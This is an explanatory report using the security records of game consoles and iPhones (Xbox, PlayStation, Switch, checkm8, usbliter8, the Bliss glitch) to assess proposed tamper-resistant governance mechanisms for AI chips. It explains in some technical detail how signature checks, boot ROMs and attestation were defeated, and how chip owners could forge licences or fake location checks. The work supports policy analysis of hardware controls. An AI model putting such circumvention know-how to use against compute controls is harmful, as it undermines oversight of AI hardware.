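# Game console and iPhone security as evidence on tamper-resistant AI chips

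## Why consoles and iPhones are cited in the debate on AI chips

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. The most powerful are installed by the thousand in data centres, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. Some researchers propose building such rules into the hardware through on-chip governance mechanisms. These are security features in a chip, or in hardware attached to it, that enforce rules about the chip's use or verify compliance with them. One version is the operating licence, a signed permission that must be renewed periodically or the chip stops working.

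Any such mechanism has to work against the chip's owner, which is an unusual demand. A bank keeps its servers in a locked room, and its security staff worry mostly about people outside. The owner of a restricted chip can open the housing, measure what happens inside, and destroy a dozen units to learn how the chip works.

Makers of game consoles and phones have dealt for decades with customers who want to bypass their devices' security. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo want their consoles to run only approved games, and Apple wants the iPhone to run only approved software, but a fair number of owners want a jailbreak, which removes those limits. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier connected a reported theft of that console's root keys with a problem he and Adam Shostack had written about in 1999, in which the maker hides a secret inside a device and then gives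 the device to the person who must not learn it. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) made the link to AI chips directly, writing that licence-controlled chips are conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), which protects games and films from copying.

### What happens when an iPhone starts

These devices rely largely on digital signatures for their security. Apple keeps a private key, a very large secret number, and builds the matching public key into its phones. To approve a program, Apple computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the private key. The phone computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If even one bit of the program has changed, the check fails. The public key cannot make signatures, so an owner who reads out all the start-up code still cannot approve their own program.

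When an iPhone powers up, its main processor first runs the boot ROM, which Apple calls SecureROM. This code is fixed in the silicon at manufacture. SecureROM checks the signature on a second program, the boot loader, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The boot loader does the same for the core of the operating system, which in turn checks the apps. This sequence is called a chain of trust because each step depends on the one before it.

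Nothing checks the boot ROM. It can start the chain because nobody, including Apple, can alter it. Apple can fix a flaw later in the chain with a software update, but a flaw in the boot ROM remains in every phone with that chip for the life of the phone. Because millions of phones share the same code, such a flaw could also allow a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every device of the same type with little extra effort.

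A signature also doesn't prove that software is current. An old version of the operating system with a known vulnerability still has the valid signature Apple gave it at release. Apple therefore approves each installation separately, for one particular phone, and stops approving versions it has replaced. Designers of a licence for AI chips face the same problem and must require software to be current as well as genuine.

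Even flawless code would not make a device secure, because an attacker who has the device can make its processor misbehave. Fault injection, or glitching, means disturbing a chip's power, clock or reset signal so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. If that instruction is the one that halts start-up after a bad signature, the device continues as though the signature were good. Sergio Prado's *Breaking the console* gives a crude early example. Nintendo fitted its cartridge consoles with a small lockout chip that stopped them from running without an approved cartridge, and some unlicensed manufacturers used a voltage spike to disable the chip during its check. Prado puts the later attack on the Xbox 360's signed start-up in the same class. Glitching usually requires some hardware and some work on each unit, which limits its reach unless the first success yields a secret or a bug that works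 on every unit.

All of this happens inside the phone. Remote attestation lets the chip prove to a distant party what software it is running, by sending a signed report. Suppose an employer wants proof that a worker's phone runs genuine, current software before it can open company mail. The employer's server sends a random number, the phone combines it with a record of the software it has loaded, and a key stored in the hardware signs both. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. But attestation brings back Schneier's problem, because the phone now contains a secret worth stealing. An owner who extracts the key can run any software and sign a report that nothing is wrong.

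### The CNAS proposal

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building security mechanisms like those in game consoles and iPhones into AI chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It begins by arguing that export controls must be broad to be effective, that broad controls hurt American firms, and that smugglers evade them anyway.

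The proposed design would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either is missing, the module would block the chip from operating. The same hardware would support remote attestation. For example, a developer could prove how much computation a training run used without showing anyone the code or the data.

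A licensed chip stops computing when it stops receiving renewals, whereas an iPhone that never goes online again keeps working on whatever software it has. People who hope for a jailbreak often keep a phone on an old version for that reason. Aarne, Fist and Withers point out that users of licensed chips would have to install the patch when someone finds a vulnerability. A patch can't fix code in a boot ROM, however, and the security module would presumably have one. Relying on a single module also gives attackers a single target. To address this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which would check separately for current authorisation.

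It is unclear how much of this already exists. According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, and moderate effort would probably close the gaps. Wired, in a story that CNAS (2024) excerpted, reported that Nvidia's training chips already come with secure cryptographic modules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, reports that leading AI chips lack a dedicated hardware security module, though Nvidia's have a broader-purpose "GPU System Processor". These statements may all be true, because a chip can do cryptography without having a processor devoted mainly to protecting keys. Apple's chips include such a processor, the Secure Enclave, which is separate from the main processor and protects keys and passcode checks even if an attacker controls the main one.

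Aarne, Fist and Withers ask for different levels of security in three settings, which they call minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. They use "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, whether a company dodging a regulation or a foreign state. Judging by the names, the owner in the first setting has little reason to attack the chip, the owner in the second would attack it but needs to avoid getting caught, and the owner in the third does not care about getting caught.

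Their rollout would also happen in stages. In the short term, firmware updates would add an early form of operating licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for countries where diversion is likely. Makers would then make the chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. In later generations, they would try to make the chips tamper-proof, so that interference fails or disables the device, though no engineer can guarantee this. CNAS estimates that leading firms, once committed to the work, would need between 18 months and 4 years of intensive engineering to make the hardware secure enough.

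A tamper-proof chip must respond to an intrusion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists a few possible responses: deleting the key the chip needs to start, blowing internal fuses, or erasing the calibration values that its connections to other hardware depend on. The enclosure that detects the intrusion must also let out a lot of heat and allow very fast data links. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the conflict between these requirements as an unsolved engineering problem.

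The difference between tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips matters a great deal, because evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector sees it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, CNAS, 2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Tamper-evident seals would not help with chips smuggled this way, because inspectors could not reach the chips to check them.

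A tamper-evident seal might be enough under a treaty whose members accept inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues for roughly that standard even against states with their own chip laboratories: circumvention should cost weaker attackers more than compliance, and the strongest attackers should leave evidence behind. Nobody inspects console owners' homes for broken seals, and a maker that detects a modified console can usually do no more than ban it from online play. The security record of consoles is therefore evidence mainly about whether hardware can be made tamper-proof, which is harder than making tampering evident.

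### What the track record does in the argument

The published summary of *Secure, Governable Chips* cites familiar products first of all to show that on-chip security mechanisms already exist. They keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone. Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These examples show that the mechanisms are widely used, but they are weaker evidence that the mechanisms can resist a chip's owner. Google owns the chips it checks and has no reason to defeat its own checks. The iPhone and the gaming computer are closer cases because the mechanism restrains the person holding the device. Aarne, Fist and Withers concede that commercial versions are "not typically designed to defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access".

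The full report covers past performance in a section titled "The Track Record of Similar Technology". Rohlf writes that the section has good examples and also cites "a counter example", the Secure Enclave, which he says has largely held up to various attacks in recent years. He does not list the other examples, but since the counterexample is a device that held up, the others presumably did not, or not for long. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* similarly states that evidence for the practical success of tamper-proofing "has been limited", citing the CNAS report.

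Consistent with this reading, the summary concludes that designers must harden existing technologies before anyone relies on them against an active adversary. It also recommends that the US government have people attack the mechanisms early, through red-teaming (attacks by invitation), bug bounties and a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips.

The failures are a reason not to rely on ordinary commercial security for AI chips, while Apple's Secure Enclave suggests that a maker who puts in the effort can do better. But one example is weak evidence, and Rohlf doubts how well it transfers to AI chips, since an adversary would spend far more on defeating an export control than anyone spends on a jailbreak.

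Fist, Burga and Chilukuri used the same example in December 2024. They call the Secure Enclave "a highly reliable HEM", short for hardware-enabled mechanism, their term for on-chip governance mechanisms and similar features in other products. They contrast it with the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency design with a back door through which officials could access private data. The comparison mostly concerns privacy and whose interests a chip serves, and has little to do with how long a chip can withstand attacks by its owner. They also credit the Secure Enclave with ensuring that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device. This is imprecise, because on an iPhone that is mostly the job of the chain of trust that begins in SecureROM, which attackers have had more success against than the Secure Enclave. The paper does repeat the earlier warning that existing mechanisms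 need significant hardening against well-resourced attackers.

Two of the mechanisms in that paper depend heavily on keeping the hardware's secrets from its owner. Under offline licensing, a chip uses up its licence as it computes, and slows down or turns off when it has done the authorised amount of work. An owner who could forge licences or disable the usage meter would have an unrestricted chip. Location verification times a chip's reply to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The timing is only meaningful if the chip signs its reply, and an owner who extracted the signing key could leave a decoy to answer from the permitted country while the real chip worked elsewhere.

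### Where the requirements stand in late 2026

Location checks are the part of this programme closest to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025, would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips so that officials can detect diversion. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement. It could choose among several means, including location pings and periodic on-site audits, which need no security feature in the chip (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a further stage, under the Commerce and Defense departments, that could make anti-tamper features or throttling mandatory within two years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which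 Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, relaying MIT Technology Review). In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, but the company would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to fold three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire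 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described his approval as the last the bills needed to join the package. Congress had not passed the package as of 5 December. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that, in terms nearly the same as CNAS's 2024 proposal for an operating licence, would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, with verification before the chip could connect.

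## Game consoles from the first Xbox to the PlayStation 5

In 2001, Microsoft launched the Xbox, one of the first home consoles to check signatures from start-up onwards. The table lists the main public breaks since then. "Partial" means attackers ran their own code without controlling the deepest layers of the system.

| Console and launch | Public break | Kind of flaw | Could the maker patch it? | What an owner needed |
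|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, November 2001 | 2002 | Secret code and key readable on the circuit board; faulty integrity check | Not in consoles already sold | An add-on chip; later, a doctored saved game |
| Xbox 360, November 2005 | 2006 (disc drive), 2007 (software), 2011 (reset glitch) | Unprotected drive firmware; software bug; fault injection | The software bug, yes; the glitch, only in new hardware | For the glitch, a cheap add-on chip and soldering |
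| PlayStation 3, November 2006 | 2010 | Repeated random number in signatures | Not easily | Software only |
| Xbox One, November 2013 | 2024 (partial), March 2026 | Software bug; double voltage glitch on the boot ROM | The bug, yes; the glitch, no | For the glitch, a 2013 model and several hardware changes |
| Switch, March 2017 | 2018 | Bug in the boot ROM | Only in new hardware | A piece of wire and a USB connection |
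| PlayStation 5, November 2020 | 2022 (partial) | Software bugs | Yes | A console on vulnerable software |
| Xbox Series X and S, November 2020 | 2024 (partial) | Software bug | Yes | A console on vulnerable software |
| Switch 2, June 2025 | October 2026 (partial) | Software bug | Yes | A particular app from Nintendo's shop |

### The first Xbox and the Xbox 360

Microsoft sold its consoles below cost and made its money on games, so piracy threatened the whole business. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, traces the first Xbox's security failure partly to cost-cutting. A custom processor with room for the boot ROM would have been expensive, so Microsoft put the boot ROM in a support chip. Each time the console started, the boot code and the key for decrypting the next program travelled unencrypted over the connection between that chip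 and the processor. Microsoft assumed that this connection was too fast for amateurs to read. In 2002 Andrew Huang, a student at MIT, read it with hardware he had built.

The first Xbox's boot ROM was supposed to detect any change to the program it loaded next, even if an attacker had the key needed to read that program. Microsoft had planned to use a cipher in which changing one byte garbles everything after it, so the boot ROM only had to check that the last 32 bits were correct. Late in the design, Microsoft switched to a cipher in which a change near the beginning leaves the last 32 bits intact, and did not notice that this made the check useless. Microsoft's repair also failed, because hackers could read the new key in the same way as the old one, and the fingerprint algorithm it added gives the same result for certain pairs of different inputs.

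Owners then needed only a modchip, a small add-on circuit, and some versions required no soldering. Later they didn't need a modchip at all. Prado describes how people used doctored saved-game files to take control of several Xbox games. Xbox games ran with full system privileges, so one badly written game was enough to give an attacker control of the whole console.

For the Xbox 360, Microsoft paid for a custom processor with the boot ROM inside it, which ended the eavesdropping. The processor also had fuses, tiny links that it can blow but never restore. They stored a key unique to each console and a record of installed updates, so that owners couldn't go back to an old version with known bugs. A hypervisor, a small program that sits beneath the operating system and supervises it, checked the signature on any code before it ran.

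The design was much better, but attackers got in through implementation mistakes. The hypervisor checked only half of a 64-bit number and then used all of it. Microsoft patched that bug, so hackers looked for a way to reinstall the unpatched version. The check that blocked them compared a secret value one byte at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so the time it took revealed how much of a guess was right. This let hackers guess the 16 bytes one after another in at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, attempts, instead of up to 2^128 for guessing them all at once. Harrison and colleagues report that the procedure took less than a day.

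In 2011 two hackers known as GliGli and Tiros released the reset glitch, an attack on the Xbox 360. Their modchip sent the processor a reset pulse too short to reset it, just as the start-up code was comparing the next program's fingerprint with the expected one. The comparison then came out as a match, and the console ran altered software. Microsoft added random delays and repeated checks, but hackers found ways to restore the older start-up code. Microsoft also removed the board connections that the modchips used for timing, but hobbyists could soon buy a plastic clip that picked up the same signals at the processor. Harrison and colleagues say that the last version of the motherboard stopped the glitch.

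The disc drives, which came from several suppliers, had an even worse security record. One revision had no security. A later one relied on a wire inside a chip package to prevent rewriting, and hackers cut the wire with a drill, using commercial kits that set the drill's position and depth.

Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people widely consider the final Xbox 360 hardware secure against physical attack. In October 2026, a developer called Grimdoomer released Peer Pressure, a persistent software modification that needs no modchip. According to *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026), it gets past the hypervisor by exploiting the slow response of a mechanical hard drive.

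### What Microsoft changed for the Xbox One

Tony Chen, a security engineer on the Xbox team, explained the next design in two talks in 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) started from the premise that Microsoft could not trust any data the console read from flash storage, the hard drive or even main memory. The team also assumed that the owner could tamper with every exposed pin on the board.

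According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft wanted modifying a console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, because at that price piracy would save most owners nothing. Tools for altering the circuits inside a chip cost thousands of dollars, so Microsoft left such attacks out of its planning and moved everything worth protecting into the main chip. The $600 applies to each console, however, and one enthusiast might spend more than that on research that other owners can then use.

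The Xbox One's main chip contained a separate security processor with its own boot ROM. It handled all the console's secret keys and never let the main processor read them, whereas on the Xbox 360 anyone who took over the main processor could read important keys. The hypervisor ran games, system functions and hardware drivers in compartments and encrypted the memory of each with a different key. Microsoft also planned for some of these protections to fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the attack that eventually broke the console, describes the operating system, hypervisor and firmware as disposable. Breaking one version did not let anyone decrypt or run the next.

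That left the boot ROM as the only critical code that Microsoft could never replace, and the team protected it against the methods that had worked on the Xbox 360. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* reports that the chip had no reset pin that attackers could use and no way for them to slow its clock. Microsoft switched off the diagnostic signals and inserted 37 pauses of random length, so that attackers could not predict when a given step would happen. The pauses took up about half of the instructions the processor executed while running the boot ROM. The code also recorded each step it completed and halted if one was missing.

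Chen correctly said in 2019 that nobody had cracked the Xbox One for piracy in nearly six years. He said the same of the PlayStation 4, but hackers had already released exploits for it and some owners were playing copied games.

### The Bliss attack

The Xbox One went on sale on 22 November 2013, and its boot ROM remained unbroken for more than twelve years. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on it, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference. The CyberSec Guru reports that he began the work in early 2024 and had never glitched a chip before.

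The boot ROM had no known software bug to exploit. Mike Hearn, who outlined the talk in a Hacker News thread, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026), posted by crtasm, says it had none at all. Gaasedelen instead disturbed the chip's supply voltage for a fraction of a microsecond. If he did this while the processor was copying data from storage that he controlled, the processor could jump into that data and run it as code. But the boot ROM's designers had expected something like this and had divided the security processor's memory into compartments, so that code that took over one could not reach the others. He therefore needed another glitch earlier in the same start-up to make the processor skip the step that turned the compartments on.

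Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1%. Both have to work in the same start-up, so even with good settings only about one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. To find those settings, the attacker built his own measuring equipment and ran campaigns of between 100,000 and several million automatic restarts. According to The CyberSec Guru, he also used AI extensively to write emulators on which he could simulate attacks.

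The successful attack gave him control before the console had checked any signature. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, reports a complete compromise that lets an attacker run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. Hearn adds that a console broken this way could hide its altered software from Microsoft's servers, but the servers could still identify it as a 2013 model. Microsoft could in principle treat every console of that model as suspect.

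Using the attack is much cheaper than finding it was. The CyberSec Guru says it requires a low-cost microcontroller, a few other parts and some soldering, and reports that the glitches succeed within 1 to 30 minutes. The parts cost far less than Chen's $600. But Pure Xbox (2026) calls it a very difficult glitch that few owners would want to attempt. TechSpot thought the practical threat to Microsoft was limited because newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One.

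Bliss works only on the original hardware. According to the fullest explanation, on the blog The CyberSec Guru, Microsoft had turned on monitors inside the chip that detect sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014, and later models also split start-up and security between two processors. The blog is not an authoritative source, but *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, also lists glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X. If the 2014 date is right, some consoles in the original casing have working monitors too. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the monitors, but he has no plans to try.

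An earlier exploit, Collateral Damage, was published in 2024 and attacked the part of the system that runs apps. One of its contributors wrote on Hacker News that he did not consider it a proper hack, because it never reached the host operating system that controls the rest. Other people still extracted decrypted games. That is a serious loss for a maker whose main worry is piracy, even with the boot ROM intact.

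### Was it the engineering or the lack of a motive?

Microsoft also gave people fewer reasons to attack the Xbox One. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* argues that this did more to protect the console than its hypervisor or boot ROM did. Microsoft let owners pay $19 for a developer mode that could run home-made software and emulators (programs that imitate older consoles). Nearly all the games were also available on PC, where pirates could get them more easily.

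This explanation is plausible, but it has some problems. Microsoft opened developer mode to ordinary owners only in 2016, when the console had already gone more than two years without being hacked. The first Xbox was hacked in less than a year. Developer mode doesn't run copied games, so it didn't help pirates, although they could copy the PC versions instead. The article's account of the PlayStation 3 also weakens its case, because it suggests that official access can attract attackers as well as satisfy them. Sony officially allowed owners to run Linux on that console, and the article says this created a community of researchers who were already probing the hypervisor.

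Gaasedelen's work gives a better idea of how much the engineering contributed. He said he no longer plays video games and had no interest in piracy, so developer mode and PC games would not have deterred him. His work still took about two years, on the earliest and weakest version of the hardware, which is impressive for a $499 console. But that one skilled person with modern tools could do it in that time also suggests that the twelve years overstate the difficulty. Lack of interest probably explains much of the other ten years. Rohlf notes that restricted AI chips would attract far more effort.

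### A broken signature, a boot ROM bug and some published keys

The PlayStation 3's security failed because of a mistake in how Sony made its signatures, which no chip designer could have prevented. Sony's signature scheme, ECDSA, needs a new secret random number for every signature. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow revealed that Sony had used the same number every time.

Call the private key *d*, the random number *k* and the fingerprint of the program *z*. A signature consists of two published numbers, *r* and *s*. The first depends only on *k* and public constants, and the second is *s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*, with all arithmetic done modulo a large public number. If two signatures share the same *k*, they also share the same *r*, and the rest follows in two lines:

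*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁) / *r*

Every value on the right of the first line is public, so an attacker can calculate *k* and then use the second line to calculate the private key. George Hotz published the key soon afterwards, and anyone could then sign software that existing consoles accepted as Sony's own. Prado notes that Sony could not easily revoke the key because the consoles' root of trust relied on it. This was a full class break, and owners needed no special hardware to use it. A regulator that signs operating licences for AI chips would also have to protect its signing process carefully.

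The Nintendo Switch had a serious flaw in the boot ROM of its processor, the Tegra X1. The chip was made by Nvidia, now the leading maker of AI chips. The boot ROM included a recovery mode that accepted data over USB without properly limiting how much it copied into a fixed area of memory. An oversized message overwrote the address of the next instruction, so the processor ran the attacker's code before checking any signature. Unlike Bliss, the attack didn't depend on luck or precise timing. Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed the bug in 2018, about a year after the console's launch. Nintendo could fix it only in consoles with a revised chip, and millions of earlier ones remain vulnerable.

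The PlayStation 5 keys that appeared online on 31 December 2025 can decrypt the console's start-up code but cannot sign it, so the leak was less damaging than much of the press coverage suggested. Sony encrypts the code to keep it secret and signs it to prevent changes, using different keys for each. Every console must contain the decryption keys, but the private signing key never has to leave Sony. People can use the published keys to read the start-up code and look for bugs, which makes a future break more likely. They still cannot produce altered code that a PlayStation 5 will accept, whereas Hotz's key made this possible on the PlayStation 3. Sony cannot change keys built into the chips of consoles it has already sold, so the code that depends on them will stay readable.

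### The newest consoles in late 2026

The PlayStation 5's more immediate problem was ordinary software bugs. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported in September that an exploit called Relapse could already run the latest games. Harper's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice* (2026) warned owners that using it was risky.

The Switch 2 had its first public jailbreak in October 2026, sixteen months after launch. A developer known as pepsipu exploited *SmileBASIC 4*, a programming tool sold in Nintendo's online shop. Harper (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*, reports that he had help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The jailbreak lets people modify games, but Parreno (2026), in *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*, says it cannot run copied ones, and Gaming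 Reinvented's *ns2jb Switch 2 Jailbreak Released* (2026) adds that it disappears when the console restarts. Nintendo seems to have withdrawn the tool from sale, and by 10 November an update had apparently fixed the vulnerability, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*. The jailbreak did not involve the boot ROM. One participant in the Hacker News thread says that the Switch 2's security processors run each instruction on two cores and compare the results, which should make glitching much harder.

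The deepest break that Prado lists for the Xbox Series consoles is the 2024 software exploit that also worked on the Xbox One. Microsoft now seems less concerned with keeping hobbyists out. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes Microsoft's new Xbox Labs division as an attempt to embrace AI-assisted modding.

### How many of these breaks were avoidable?

Harrison and colleagues looked at more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, including those on the Xbox and Xbox 360, and concluded that sound architecture and careful implementation would have prevented most of them. They sorted the attacks by what the designers had failed to do, such as check stored code or encrypt secrets before they left a chip. The console attacks fit this conclusion well, since Microsoft could have kept the first Xbox's key off the board, and a comparison that always took the same time would have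 defeated the guessing attack on the Xbox 360.

The finding partly depends on hindsight, though. Harrison and colleagues count the reset glitch as an implementation error, and by that standard Bliss would be one too, even though Microsoft had designed the boot ROM to withstand several glitches. About a year and a half before Gaasedelen's talk, their review also said that the newest consoles had no known modchip vulnerabilities. Designers can therefore follow all of the review's recommendations and still learn of a mistake twelve years later.

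Their conclusion also covers only attacks on the board. Like Chen, they argue that most designers can reasonably ignore attackers who open the chip, because the cost exceeds the reward. They make an exception for highly critical systems with nation-state adversaries, where such attacks are realistic and designers also need defences inside the chip.

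## iPhones: boot ROM flaws and the Secure Enclave

An iPhone protects Apple's control over what software the phone runs. It also protects the owner's data, which Apple and the owner both want to keep from thieves. iPhones have a much better record of protecting the data than of protecting Apple's control.

An operating licence for AI chips resembles the first, because the owner gains if it fails. The Secure Enclave, which the CNAS report cited as a technology that has held up, owes its reputation mainly to the second. Its attacker is usually a thief or a police examiner who has the phone but not the passcode. Because the phone derives its encryption keys partly from the passcode, an attacker who skips the passcode check still cannot decrypt the data. A licensed chip, by contrast, already contains everything it needs to compute, unless its designers make the computation depend on something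 the licence supplies.

### From public jailbreaks to private sales

Jailbreaking used to be easy. In 2010 an owner could do it by visiting a website called JailbreakMe. That year George Hotz, who later published the PlayStation 3's signing key, released limera1n, which exploited a flaw in the iPhone 4's boot ROM.

Public jailbreaks for current iPhones later became rare. Afonin (2026), in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*, attributes this "jailbreak drought" to Apple's hardening of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Afonin writes for Elcomsoft, which sells tools for extracting data from phones.

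Money is another reason. In 2015 the exploit broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak, and soon announced that a team had earned it. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the makers of mercenary spyware target a very small number of people with exploit chains that cost millions of dollars. A public jailbreak shows Apple what to fix, so a flaw is worth more to these buyers if it stays secret.

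### checkm8

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a bug in the USB code of SecureROM. It worked on every chip from the A5 to the A11, which included every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). An attacker needed physical access to the phone, but for most models the only equipment required was a computer and a cable. Because the exploit was free and Apple could not patch the bug, checkm8 was a class break affecting hundreds of millions of devices.

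checkm8 gave an attacker control only until the phone restarted, and the attacker then had to run it again. That was good enough for many purposes. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a security consultancy, lists the jailbreak tool checkra1n and the police tools Cellebrite and GrayKey among the products that have used it.

### usbliter8

The next public boot ROM exploit came almost seven years later, on 18 June 2026, when the security company Paradigm Shift published *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) with working code for the A12 and A13 chips and two related Apple Watch chips. The blog HackingPassion describes Paradigm Shift as a European company that sells exploits to defence and police clients. The affected phones include the iPhone XS, XR and 11 and the second iPhone SE. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) pointed out that some of the affected devices were still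 running Apple's latest operating system.

The exploit combines two faults. The first is in the USB controller, whose design Apple bought from the chip-design company Synopsys. To save time, the controller writes incoming data to memory without involving the main processor, and malformed USB messages can make it write to the wrong place. The second fault is in Apple's start-up code. Chips usually have a memory guard that would block such a write by confining the controller to its own area, but the code left this guard in bypass mode, so it let everything through. An attacker can therefore overwrite data that SecureROM depends on and take control before SecureROM has checked any signature.

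The attack fails on the A11 and the A14 because neither chip has both of the faults it needs, though checkm8 already worked on the A11. The A13 was harder to attack than the A12 because its boot ROM used pointer authentication, which puts a cryptographic mark on the addresses the processor jumps to so that an attacker can't simply substitute others. According to 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*, the researchers got around this by corrupting several parts of memory in stages.

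An attacker needs physical access to the phone, which must be in a recovery mode and connected by cable to a small microcontroller board that costs a few dollars. An ordinary computer's USB hardware cannot send the malformed messages the attack requires. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the attack takes less than two seconds. The attack's effect disappears when the phone restarts. The attacker doesn't have to open the phone or solder anything, so usbliter8 is much easier to use than the Bliss attack on the Xbox One.

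Forensic companies immediately started building on the exploit. Paradigm Shift's code could start a single altered program or switch on a debugging connection that requires special equipment. In July, Elcomsoft released a modified version for the A12 that can also read and write memory and makes the phone accept unsigned system software in Apple's usual format (*A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches*, 2026). Existing tools for restoring iPhones therefore work with it, and Elcomsoft considers the A12 exploit as capable as its predecessors. The company had not done the same for the A13 and was still adding the exploit to its commercial product.

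Magnet Forensics, which makes GrayKey, sued Paradigm Shift and one of its own former exploit engineers on 7 July. According to a forum summary of the complaint, *Magnet Forensics sues former contractor for leaking iPhone exploit*, Magnet already had a secret boot ROM exploit for the A12 and A13 and alleges that usbliter8 is essentially the same one. 9to5Mac reports that Magnet wants damages and the publication removed. A judge ordered the exploit taken offline (Chawake, 2026, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*), but by then it had been public for more than a month and Elcomsoft had released its own version.

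If Magnet is right, at least one police supplier could break into these boot ROMs before the public knew it was possible. The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long each boot ROM remained secure.

| Chips | First iPhones | Public boot ROM exploit | Time on sale before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | iPhone 4 (2010) | limera1n, October 2010 | Less than a year |
| A5 to A11 | iPhone 4S (2011) to iPhone X (2017) | checkm8, September 2019 | Two to eight years |
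| A12 and A13 | iPhone XS (2018) and iPhone 11 (2019) | usbliter8, June 2026 | Almost eight and almost seven years |
| A14 and later | iPhone 12 (2020) | None known | Six years so far for the A14 |

The trend is good for Apple, but even the A12 went unbroken for a much shorter time than the first Xbox One, and far more people had reason to attack the A12.

### How the Secure Enclave works

The Secure Enclave has its own processor, operating system and boot ROM. It uses part of the phone's ordinary memory but encrypts everything it stores there, so software on the main processor can read only encrypted data. If anything alters that data, the Enclave detects the change and stops accepting requests until the phone restarts. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* also describes a defence against glitching, in which circuits monitor the voltage and the clock and stop the Enclave if either leaves the safe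 range.

Each phone's Enclave contains a different secret key. Since the A9 chip, the Enclave has generated this key itself during manufacture, and Apple keeps no copy. Even the Enclave's own software can't read the key, only use it. The phone combines the key with the passcode to derive the keys that protect the owner's data. An attacker therefore has to run every passcode guess on that phone, rather than copying the storage and guessing on a faster computer.

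This isn't enough by itself, because passcodes are short. According to Apple's platform security guide, each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so an attacker with unlimited guesses could try all million six-digit codes in roughly 22 hours. The phone therefore has to limit the number of guesses, but an attacker who can reset the count of failed guesses can get around the limit.

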